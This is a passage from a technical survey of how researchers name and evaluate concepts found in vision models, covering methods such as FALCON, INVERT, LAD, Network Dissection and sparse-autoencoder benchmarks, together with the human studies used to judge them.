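from the 20,000 most common English words. Among the latents with the best-fitting names were "turquoise", "sunglasses" and "asleep", which was active on sleeping animals of different species. The method can't name directions in a model like DINOv2, which has no vectors for words.

Wittenmayer and colleagues had to adapt this method for an SAE that learns general concepts first and adds detail with later latents. In such an SAE, the direction for "leatherback turtle" may contain only what distinguishes that species from other turtles, and the word nearest to this difference could be almost anything. They therefore looked for more general latents, such as "turtle", that were nearly always active on the same patches, and added their directions to the specific latent's direction before searching for a name. They also used a larger vocabulary that included phrases.

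### Several words instead of one

A single word is often too broad. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALCON, a method that returns a short list of words and tries to remove the ones that are too general. It crops the images that strongly activate a feature to the region responsible, then uses CLIP to find the five best-fitting captions for each crop in a collection of 400 million. A word's score for one crop is the highest similarity among those captions that contain it, or 0 if none does. Its overall score is the average over all crops.

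For one feature, the crops showed komondors, large white dogs with coats like mops. "White" scored highest (0.37), followed by "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). FALCON then searched for contrast images, which activate this feature weakly but resemble the komondor photos in every other feature. The captions for these images also contained "white" and "dog", so FALCON dropped both words.

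The contrast images show that being a white dog is not enough to activate the feature, but not whether the feature would respond to a corded coat on something other than a dog. Someone who reads "shaggy, coat, corded" might expect it to respond to a mop, which would have to be tested with a picture of a mop.

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, which builds longer names by joining labels with AND, OR and NOT. It needs only images that people have already labelled, without captions or CLIP. For ImageNet, the labels were 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories such as "truck". INVERT measures how well a label fits a unit by the AUC, the probability that a random image with the label activates the unit more strongly than a random image without it. A value of 0.5 means no relationship, and 1 means that every image with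 the label ranks above every image without it. There are too many combinations to try every one, so the program extends only the most promising ones at each step.

One neuron in a ResNet18 received three different names, depending on how large a share of the images the name had to cover:

| Name | Share of images covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
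| recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

Bykov and colleagues call this a trade-off between simplicity and precision. The activations alone do not determine how broad the name should be, so someone has to decide. The AUC of 0.96 is also less impressive than it looks, because the narrowest name covers only 150 of the 50,000 images. For the average image among those 150, about 4% of the remaining images, or 2,000, activate the neuron more strongly. Someone looking through the neuron's strongest images could therefore see many that the name does not cover.

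A classifier's output neurons allow a partial check of naming software, because their correct names are known. INVERT identified the right class for 73% to 87% of them in three ImageNet classifiers. Network Dissection, an older program that compares a unit's active regions with regions labelled by people, was right for about 19%, although it had only rough boxes around the objects. Output neurons should be the easiest to name, since training pushes each of them to match one label.

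### How people judged the names

Rao and colleagues asked 22 people to judge 24 units, each shown with 12 of its top images, four from each of three datasets. They asked whether the images shared a concept that a person could understand, and whether the assigned word described it. People answered on a five-point scale and could choose "not applicable" for the second question if they saw no common concept.

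Fifteen of the units were SAE latents, and nine were ordinary neurons from CLIP's image output, named by CLIP-Dissect. The latents generally did better on both questions. The researchers sampled latents whose directions were close to, moderately close to or far from the nearest word. The farther the word, the less people thought the images had in common, and some of the most distant latents seemed to represent no understandable concept.

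This is useful because every latent has a measured distance to its nearest word, and a large distance can serve as a warning. The comparison with ordinary neurons is harder to interpret. Both the kind of unit and the naming program differed, so the names could be better simply because the units were easier to name. People also saw the word while deciding whether the images shared a concept, and a suggestion such as "window" can make a loose set of images look more coherent.

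Benou and Riklin Raviv compared the patch-by-patch program with CLIP-Dissect on the same SAE latents. Their 32 participants saw the five images that most activated a latent, with maps of where it was active. They then chose the best description from four options: the patch-by-patch program's label, CLIP-Dissect's label, a random label and "None of the above". Participants preferred the patch-by-patch labels.

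The random label and the fourth option make this a better test than asking people to approve a name. But the study covered only 15 latents, all chosen because the two programs disagreed about them. It therefore helps someone choose between the programs, but not estimate how often either is right, because it excludes latents that both programs gave the same wrong label.

FALCON's results look stronger. Kalibhat and colleagues showed people image crops that strongly activated each feature, contrast images, and the six best words for the feature. Three people judged each feature, and a majority rated 84% of the words relevant. The judges' selections overlapped by 79% on average. In a second study of 115 features, people compared descriptions from FALCON, Network Dissection and MILAN, a program trained on descriptions that people had written for image regions. They chose FALCON's description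 as the best 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% of the time, and Network Dissection's almost never.

The question favoured FALCON, however, because participants had to find the description that fitted the strongly activating images but not the contrast images, and FALCON was the only one of the three that had used contrast images. The researchers had also selected features that responded strongly to more than ten images, only about a fifth of the total. One feature they show was active for both rockets and morel mushrooms, but they could see nothing the two had in common. When they looked only at images that also activated a second feature, just the mushrooms remained. FALCON can name such pairs, but the 84% is weak evidence about the many single features it leaves out.

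To avoid suggesting answers, Wittenmayer and colleagues had people name the concepts themselves, then compared those names with the program's. They showed each of 908 concepts and 92 random sets of images to five people, who could answer "NA" if they couldn't think of a name. On average, the names people gave were closer in meaning to the program's name for the same concept than to names chosen at random from the program's list. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance alone (p < 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁶).

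The p-value is that small partly because there were thousands of answers, and it doesn't mean that the names were close. If the program calls a concept "sparrow" and people write "beak", the two will be more similar than "beak" and a random word like "kite", even though the program's name is wrong. A harder test would replace the random words with the names of similar concepts. The researchers also excluded participants who answered "NA" to almost everything. That probably removed people who weren't trying, but it may also have removed some who saw nothing to name.

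### Choosing the words first

All of these programs look for a name after someone has chosen the unit. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order with Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD). For each class, a language model first generates 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. To estimate where each phrase applies in an image, the program draws a small red circle at one position of a grid, uses CLIP to score how well the marked image fits the phrase, and repeats this for every position.

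These scores fill the table U in the formula A ≈ UV. Ordinary NMF learns both the amounts in U and the directions in V, but LAD keeps U fixed and learns only V:

minimize ‖A − UV‖² with no negative numbers in V

Every direction therefore has a phrase from the start. To explain a new image, LAD keeps the learned directions and estimates the amount of each from the classifier's activations. This step doesn't use CLIP, so a phrase that is a good fit according to CLIP can still get a small amount.

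Akash and colleagues evaluated the directions with two scores. Concept insertion measures how well the prediction recovers as the most important concepts are put back, and concept deletion measures how much it worsens as they are removed. Higher is better for both. They compared LAD with ICE, CRAFT and FACE. FACE is a newer form of NMF that is also designed to preserve the classifier's outputs. The tests used a ResNet34 on 500 ImageNet classes and a ResNet50 on 364 kinds of scene.

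| Method | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | Scenes, insertion | Scenes, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

LAD scored best on insertion and second to FACE on deletion. When the researchers let the program learn U as well, which removes the connection to words, the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They concluded that language guides the method towards directions that affect the classifier's output.

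That may be right, but the scores test the directions, not the names. No one judged whether "pointy ears" was a good description, and the researchers did not try the method with the wrong words. If CLIP's scores for different phrases are nearly the same across an image, each learned direction could lie close to the average activation for the class, and removing it would damage the prediction whatever phrase was assigned to it. A simple negative control would be to explain cats with the phrases for electric guitars. If the deletion score stayed near 0.9, the names would have little to do with the result.

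The medical tests show how software can attach a name to the wrong evidence. On photos of skin lesions, LAD's deletion score was only 0.418, though still higher than CRAFT's and FACE's. Most of the concepts were on the lesion's border or the skin around it, while dermatologists rely heavily on the structure inside the lesion. "Fluid filled", for instance, formed a ring around the edge of a vascular lesion. Akash and colleagues report this as a limitation and advise against reading the names as complete clinical reasoning.

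They also report a negative result for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The rebuilt activations gave the same prediction as the originals 98% of the time, and insertion was 0.98. But deletion was 0.02, meaning that removing the named concepts changed almost nothing.

Part of the reason is that the network makes its prediction from a class token, an extra vector that collects information from the patches as they pass through the layers. LAD changed the patch vectors near the end of the network but left this token unchanged, so the token still held most of what the network needed. The researchers therefore warn against comparing the 0.02 with results for convolutional networks. The same objection seems to apply to the two scores of 0.98, because if removing the patch concepts hardly affects the prediction, a poor reconstruction of the patches would hardly affect it either.

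In the concept maps, only some phrases for colours and textures, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, marked the right place. "Large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded" marked the rock and water around a crocodile. "Cold blooded" was a poor candidate because nobody can see it in a photo, but the method still had to give it a direction.

### When no word is right

A program that names latents by picking the best match will always assign a name, even when the match is poor. Rao and colleagues showed their participants a set of unrelated images labelled "specified" as an example of a failure. They also built a classifier for land and water birds from named latents. Four of its five most important latents for land birds were named "sparrow", "parrot", "crow" and "forest", but the other was named "clic".

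One safeguard is to have the program return "no concept" when the best match is poor. For one of their comparisons, Rao and colleagues dropped latents whose nearest word was too far away, and FALCON discards words with low scores. INVERT tests whether a label fits better than chance, but at the usual 5% threshold, a unit unrelated to any label would pass the test for about 74 of the 1,473 single labels. Because the program reports the best of many labels, the threshold must be much stricter than for one label chosen in advance.

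A poor match may also mean that the vocabulary lacks the right word for a clear concept. Rao and colleagues found two latents that were both named "bridges". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each latent got the more specific name that fit it. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. A reader who saw only "prague" would probably think the latent was related to the city.

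Such a mistake can hide a fault in the model. INVERT named one neuron in a ResNet18 "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues knew that ImageNet models tend to pick up on Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 photos with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text to the probe dataset. INVERT then named the neuron "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron had one of the three largest weights for the class "carton". Without the extra photos, an analyst would have had no reason to suspect that the network might be recognising boxes by their watermarks. But the researchers knew which photos to add only because they already suspected that the model had learned to detect Chinese watermarks.

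A name can also reflect the associations of the model that assigns it rather than those of the network being studied. Bykov and colleagues object that CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and FALCON use one unexplained network to explain another. If CLIP associates airport terminals with planes, it may name another network's terminal detector "plane". Rao and colleagues found a "plane" latent that was active for an airport terminal, but they were studying CLIP itself, so the association belonged to the network under study. Wittenmayer and colleagues still saw some spurious names with their improved method and think that CLIP is the likely source. Repeating the naming with a model trained on different data could help test this. If a name changes, the naming model probably influenced it, although two models trained on similar web captions could make the same mistake.

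The most direct safeguard is to use the name to predict how the unit will respond to new images. Bykov and colleagues took the neurons in a vision transformer that best detected "boat", "house" and "lakeside" in ImageNet. They put the activations on a common scale and used the lowest of the three as a score, which is high only when all three neurons are active. On photos from a different dataset, this score detected boathouses better than any of the three neurons alone, so the names were good enough to help build a useful detector. However, a neuron that responds to any open water could also have been named "lakeside" and worked in this test. Checking for this would require photos of boats and houses by the open sea.

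## Comparing discovered concepts with human annotations

Many image datasets already contain human judgements about concepts, such as outlines of every wheel and window in a photo or a note that a bird has a striped breast. Researchers can compare a unit's activations with these labels instead of recruiting new participants. They can reuse one labelled dataset for any number of models, and the labels don't depend on CLIP's associations. But this approach can only find concepts that somebody has already labelled.

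### Overlap with labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) names a unit after the concept whose labelled regions best overlap the unit's active regions. It merges several labelled datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours, textures and materials to parts, objects and whole scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels.

The program runs all the images through the network and finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the photo and keeps the region M above the threshold. For every concept, it then compares M with the labelled region L across the whole dataset:

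IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The intersection over union (IoU) of two regions is the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label, and the unit counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

A unit can pass this threshold with little overlap. Suppose the unit's regions cover 100 squares, the labelled wheels cover 300, and they share 20. The IoU is 20/380, or 0.053, so the unit counts as a wheel detector even though 80% of its active area lies outside the wheels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for establishing what a particular unit represents.

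Bau and colleagues checked the program's labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw the 15 images that most activated a unit, with the active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The check covered only units for which people had already found a good description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted the program's label for 71% of these units, compared with 91% for descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden has too few colours and textures to describe most of the simple patterns in early layers.

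### Rotating the units

Bau and colleagues tested an earlier study's conclusion that random combinations of units are as easy to interpret as the units themselves, which would mean that naming a single unit reveals little about how the network organises information. They rotated the axes of the activation space, replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

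The rotation loses no information. In the earlier example with one channel for tyres (t) and one for grass (g), a rotation by 45 degrees gives two new units:

r₁ = (t + g)/√2  and  r₂ = (g − t)/√2

Neither r₁ nor r₂ responds to tyres alone, but the next layer can recover t as (r₁ − r₂)/√2. A network adjusted this way gives the same output for every image, so its accuracy doesn't change.

High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a network's units match human concepts. This also holds without an artificial rotation. Batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales activations, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors.

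The experiment also matters for concept discovery, because two dictionaries can contain the same information and still differ greatly in how many of their directions people have words for. It doesn't show that single units are the best directions to name, since Bau and colleagues compared them only with random directions. Researchers use methods such as sparse autoencoders to look for better directions than either.

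### Choosing a score

IoU is one of many scores for comparing activations with labels. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such scores by damaging correct labels, which should lower a sound score. In one test, they removed half of a concept's labels at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow. In the other, they added labels to random images until the concept had twice as many, which imitates a name that is too broad.

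Only five scores passed both tests: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Showing people a unit's top images and asking whether a name fits them effectively measures recall, the share of active images that the name covers. Recall never fell when the researchers added false labels.

The AUC used by the naming program INVERT had the opposite problem. When half the labels were missing, it fell noticeably for only 53% of units. To see why, suppose that 100 of 50,000 images show boats and that a unit ranks all 100 above the rest, for an AUC of 1. If 50 of them lose their label, they are counted with the 49,900 images without boats. A randomly chosen unlabelled image is still almost certain to rank below a labelled one, so the AUC falls only to about 0.9995. This may help explain why INVERT gave its highest AUC to the narrowest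 of its three truck labels.

### Different datasets, different labels

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, kept the model and the interpretability method fixed and changed only the probe dataset. The model was a ResNet18 that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene. The probe datasets, both part of Broden, were ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

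The first explanations they compared were weighted lists of concepts that predict the model's choice of scene. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts with ADE20k were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while the explanation with Pascal consisted of plaything and road. For "corn field", the concepts were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

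Network Dissection was also sensitive to the dataset. Of 123 neurons with a strong match in both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 received very different labels according to the main text and 69 according to the appendix. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

A neuron that responds to both pool tables and horses could produce this result without either label being wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked for such neurons and found that only 7 of the 69 passed the 0.04 threshold for both concepts. But this check may miss some. If a dataset contains few horses, most of the neuron's active area will be on other things, so its IoU for "horse" will be low even if it responds to every horse.

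The researchers also trained TCAV vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a similarity about 0.04 above or below zero, so the two vectors had little more in common than random ones. Apparently, many directions can separate images with a box from images without one. This is a problem for TCAV because its score depends on which direction the training happens to find.

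The datasets show the same things in different settings. Pascal's bedroom photos tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The frequencies differ too, with dogs in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. As a rough test of resemblance, they retrained the model's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the model's original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images. An explanation that uses only labelled concepts has less information than this layer, so we should not expect it to do better.

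Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure how much a neuron's label depends on the probe images. They draw 100 new probe datasets from the original, allowing repeated images, and name the neuron using each one. The user gets the smallest set of names that together account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On a ResNet50, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than those of CLIP-Dissect, which also produced abstract names such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

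According to Yan and colleagues' error bounds, estimating an AUC for a concept that appears in one image out of a thousand takes about a thousand times as many images as estimating accuracy to the same precision. Resampling can reveal the uncertainty that comes from having too few images, but not the problem that Ramaswamy and colleagues found, because every sample from Pascal draws on the same pictures of dogs and bedrooms.

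### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

If a model recognises bathrooms by their bathtubs, it must be able to recognise bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by using the features of a ResNet18 to train a simple classifier for each labelled concept. They scored concepts and scene classes by average precision, adjusted to make common and rare ones comparable. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species with labels for their visible attributes, the median was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

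They then examined ten scene classes with a method that splits each prediction into contributions from labelled concepts. All ten explanations included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, this was true of all five top concepts:

| Concept | Score |
|---|---|
| toilet | 39.9% |
| shower | 18.8% |
| countertop | 12.6% |
| bathtub | 11.1% |
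| screen door | 9.6% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations chosen from a list of labelled objects may reflect correlations and not the model's reasoning. For example, bathtubs are common in bathrooms, so a method limited to such a list will select "bathtub" even if the model relies on something else, such as white tiles.

The comparison is not entirely even, because the scene scores come from a network trained specifically to recognise scenes, while some of the concept classifiers had barely more than ten positive examples. A low score for bathtubs, for example, could mean that the features contain little information about them or that there were too few examples to learn from. The researchers repeated the test with features from a network trained on scenes and found no significant difference, which makes it less likely that the choice of features caused the low scores.

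### How many concepts people can handle

An explanation that draws on all of Broden could mention more than a thousand concepts. To find out how many concepts people can use, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants online. Participants marked which concepts from a list were present in each photo. The interface used these answers to calculate a score for each of four scene classes, and participants guessed which class the model had predicted. If they marked every concept in a photo correctly, the model's class would get the highest score. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

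| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photo | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of a photo's concepts that participants marked. For the concept explanations, "correct class" is how often participants' answers gave the model's class the highest score. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The concepts led to the correct class only slightly more often than the examples did. This difference may be due to chance, because the results varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

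In a second task, participants saw how accurately explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts reproduced the model's predictions and chose the one they preferred. Only 6% chose 64 concepts, while 82% chose 8, 16 or 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend at most 32, though they suggest that developers looking for a fault may accept a longer explanation than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The limit is based on preferences. Nobody had to recognise concepts from a longer list, and recognition had already dropped between 8 and 16 concepts.

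### Matching several latents to one attribute

Network Dissection gives each unit one label. This works poorly for sparse autoencoders, because feature splitting can spread one human concept over several latents. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) therefore start from the human concept and look for a small group of latents that together represent it.

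They record a latent as 1 for an image if it is active at all and 0 if it isn't, which gives a list that they can compare with the labels. The F1 score counts hits (active and labelled), false alarms (active but not labelled) and misses (labelled but not active):

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

In a small example, the first four of six images have a striped belly:

| | Images 1 to 6 | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
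|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | | | | |
| Latent A | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Latent B | 0 0 1 1 0 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 1 1 1 1 0 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |

The method picks latent A first because it has the higher score. It then sets aside images 1 and 2, which A already covers, and finds that latent B best fits the rest. It adds B to the group because this raises the combined F1 from 0.67 to 0.89. The search stops when adding another latent no longer helps or, in the main experiments, when the group has three latents.

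B's false alarm on image 6 stays in the result because adding latents can only add active images. This is a good reason to choose latents that rarely give false alarms, even if they miss many images. A version that gives more weight to precision produced the best matches overall.

The method adds latents one at a time, choosing each to cover what the earlier ones miss. For one autoencoder, this search reached a combined F1 of 0.34 after a correction for chance, compared with 0.08 for the ten latents with the highest individual scores.

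A larger dictionary offers more latents to choose from, which makes chance matches more likely. Even an untrained SAE matched the labels better as its dictionary grew, so Klotz and colleagues subtract its score from the trained SAE's.

They trained four kinds of SAE on CLIP and DINOv2 activations, using bird photos from CUB, which has 312 labelled attributes, and everyday scenes from COCO, which has 80 object categories. For comparison, they also used the labels to train an ordinary classifier for each attribute directly on the activations. On CUB, every SAE scored well below these classifiers. So the missing attributes are often present in CLIP's activations, but the SAE doesn't isolate them in a few latents, and a low score in this test is not evidence that the model lacks the concept.

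Reducing each latent to on or off discards how strongly it responds. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores generally did somewhat better at identifying neurons with a known function when they kept this information. Klotz and colleagues discard it deliberately, because they don't want to give credit to a latent that represents one concept when weakly active and another when strongly active. In their comparison, matches made with on/off values also responded better to changes in the images. But they measured that response with on/off values too, which probably favoured this choice.

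### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent can match a label without representing the concept that the label names. Klotz and colleagues show the four images that most activate a latent matched to "sports ball". All four are about tennis, but only two clearly show a ball. Balls and tennis courts tend to appear together in labelled photos, so it is hard to tell from the labels whether a latent represents balls or tennis. Testing the latent on a photo of a court with the ball removed could show which it represents.

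The researchers used an image-editing model, Flux2, to make two sets of such photos. In synCUB, each pair shows the same bird before and after a change to one attribute, such as a breast that goes from solid to spotted. It has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes. In synCOCO, the second image lacks one kind of object, such as an umbrella, but is otherwise the same. It has 2,534 pairs covering 79 categories.

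Their measure, TAPAScore, checks whether the matched latents respond to the edit. A group of latents counts as active if at least one member is. For each pair, the change is +1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays as it was. With Δ as the average change over all pairs,

TAPAScore = Δ_added − Δ_removed

If a belly changes from solid to striped, the "striped" group should switch on (+1) and the "solid" group should switch off (−1), which gives 1 − (−1) = 2. A tennis latent matched to "sports ball" would stay active after the ball disappears and contribute 0. Since synCOCO only removes objects, its highest possible score is 1.

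Some of the edits failed. Four of the researchers checked every synCOCO pair by hand and rejected 36% of those that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still there. For synCUB, they checked only the pairs that the automatic check had flagged. A later sample suggested that about 10% of the unflagged pairs are faulty.

Klotz and colleagues also examined attributes that the edit was not supposed to change. The latent groups for these attributes still switched on or off in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider these rates low, but 21% seems substantial for birds that are supposed to differ in only one way. This may happen because attributes share latents. If "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" both use a latent for yellow, changing the crown may also affect the match for the throat.

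### Trained, untrained and random

Klotz and colleagues first tested their measures on two negative controls, an untrained SAE and random activations. Both the matching score and TAPAScore were clearly lower for the controls than for trained SAEs, and TAPAScore was almost zero.

Other measures did worse. The MonoSemanticity score, which rates how similar the images that activate a latent are, hardly differed between the three conditions on either dataset. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which measures how well latents predict attributes, also hardly differed on the bird photos, but it did differ on COCO. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on CKNNA, which measures whether images that are close together in the original activations stay close in the SAE.

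Klotz and colleagues averaged the two monosemanticity scores over the whole SAE, although the scores were meant for single latents. The untrained SAE's higher CKNNA score is also less surprising given that random projections often preserve distances between points quite well. This result shows that preserving neighbourhoods is different from finding concepts that people recognise.

An untrained SAE is also a fairly easy control to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used harder controls, which restricted only the directions or only the activation patterns to random values. These partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting labels from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72), and did slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Running the matching score and TAPAScore on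 them would show whether high scores depend on learned concepts or merely on the SAE not being completely random.

Measures that don't use annotations also disagree with one another. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several such measures across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset. One was the MonoSemanticity score, and another measured how well a language model could predict a latent's activations from a description of it. Both are supposed to measure interpretability, but they didn't appear to correlate. Chiaburu and colleagues therefore support evaluation against known concepts.

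### Better matches, weaker responses

Klotz and colleagues varied the dictionary size from 128 to 4,096 latents. For a TopK SAE trained on CLIP's activations for the bird photos, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On COCO, the matching scores levelled off at about 512 to 1,024 latents. TAPAScore rose up to that point and then declined for three of the four kinds of SAE.

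A large dictionary has more latents for things that merely accompany an attribute, such as tennis courts, and the matching method can use these to fit the labels more closely. The edits then break the association. This would explain why a better match can go with a weaker response, although the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

The pattern has exceptions. The decline was much milder with DINOv2 on both datasets. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general concepts before detailed ones, responded best to the COCO edits at 2,048 latents with CLIP, and to the bird edits at the largest sizes with DINOv2. Among SAEs trained on CLIP's bird activations, those with higher matching scores tended to have higher TAPAScores, but on COCO the two scores were almost unrelated for groups of latents.

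Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but this advice may not apply to SAEs trained on much more data. On the bird photos, two kinds of SAE reconstructed new activations less accurately as their dictionaries grew, which the researchers interpret as overfitting. An SAE trained on millions of varied images might use 4,096 latents well. More generally, researchers should not choose a dictionary only by how well it matches labels.

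### Concepts missing from the list

All these methods depend on what the annotators chose to record. If a unit responds to the column of sunlight on rippling water, Network Dissection will either give it a poor label or count it as uninterpretable, because Broden has no such category, a limitation Bau and colleagues acknowledge. The matching score of Klotz and colleagues averages over the listed attributes, so a latent for an unlisted concept adds nothing to the score. For example, if the labels for photos of tailed frogs covered only the frogs, an SAE would not score higher for finding the human hands in those photos.

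A low score can therefore mean either that people would not recognise the concepts or that nobody had labelled them. Bau and colleagues' check with raters suggests that missing labels can matter a great deal. In AlexNet's first layer, people could describe 57 of the 96 units, but they accepted Network Dissection's label for only 37% of those.

Even listed concepts can be too specific or carry wrong labels. For "orange upperparts", three of the four bird photos that most activated the matched latents did not have the label, because the birds were orange on their undersides instead. Most people would accept this concept as "orange", but the three photos count as errors in the score. For "striped breast", at least one of the top photos showed the pattern but lacked the label. Rare concepts are a separate problem. None of the top four photos for "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts,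 probably because CUB has too few of them for the SAE to learn the concept.

More varied labels help to some extent. *Beyond SAEs* tests dictionaries on six datasets that include 47 textures, 101 foods and seven facial emotions, as well as objects and scenes. For each category, it uses 50 labelled training images to choose the best one or five directions, then calculates the score on separate images, which also reduces the risk of rewarding chance matches. But a direction for something outside these categories still does not improve the score.

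Computer-generated scenes can avoid missing or mistaken object labels. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduces PseudoKitchens, a set of realistic 3D kitchen images with complete labels and exact positions for its concepts. Researchers can use such labels to check finer concepts that a model was never taught. If a model was taught only the label "contains vegetables", for example, they can test whether a concept discovered in it corresponds to onions or carrots. However, the labels are complete only for the concepts that the designers defined. Researchers can't use them to confirm that a discovered concept means "untidy" unless someone has specified what an untidy kitchen looks like.

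## Whether explanations help people predict the model

In a prediction task, participants study an explanation and then predict what the network, or one of its units, will do with new images. Researchers score these predictions against what the network or unit actually does, so they don't need labelled concepts, unlike in comparisons with human annotations. Participants don't have to name anything, and an explanation that convinces them but leads to wrong predictions scores badly.

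### Choosing the image that activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple task that tests whether people can predict what activates a single unit of Inception V1 (another name for GoogLeNet). A unit here is a whole channel, averaged over all positions in the image. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activate a unit, nine that activate it very weakly, and two new photos, one from each extreme. They chose the new photo they thought activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

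The researchers measured how much feature visualizations help, using ordinary ImageNet photos as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with the synthetic pictures and 92% with photos. Without any reference pictures, they did little better than chance. They were also more confident with photos, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster than with synthetic pictures.

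The synthetic pictures therefore do contain information about the units, but photos contain more that people can use. This counts against the usual argument for feature visualization, that it isolates what a unit responds to while photos include much else. The test images were also photos, which may have favoured photos as explanations. Borowski and colleagues justify this choice on the grounds that people mainly want to understand how a network behaves on natural images, but synthetic pictures might still be more useful for predicting responses to unusual inputs.

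A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference pictures. With only one strongly activating picture, participants were right about 65% of the time when it was synthetic and 73% when it was a photo. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating pictures, they were right 72% of the time with synthetic pictures and 91% with photos. The first experiment used the same nine-and-nine display and found nearly the same accuracy for photos but 82% for synthetic pictures, so that 82% may have been somewhat lucky. Publications often show just one synthetic picture per unit, which was the least helpful display in the second experiment.

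People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't (p = 0.44), though a study of this size could miss a small difference. Performance also didn't differ significantly between randomly chosen units and units picked because their visualizations looked clear. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic pictures were.

Units that responded to clear object parts or shapes seemed easiest. But Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not explain how participants had done it. As in the intruder tests, a high score doesn't mean people would agree on a name.

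### Covering part of an image

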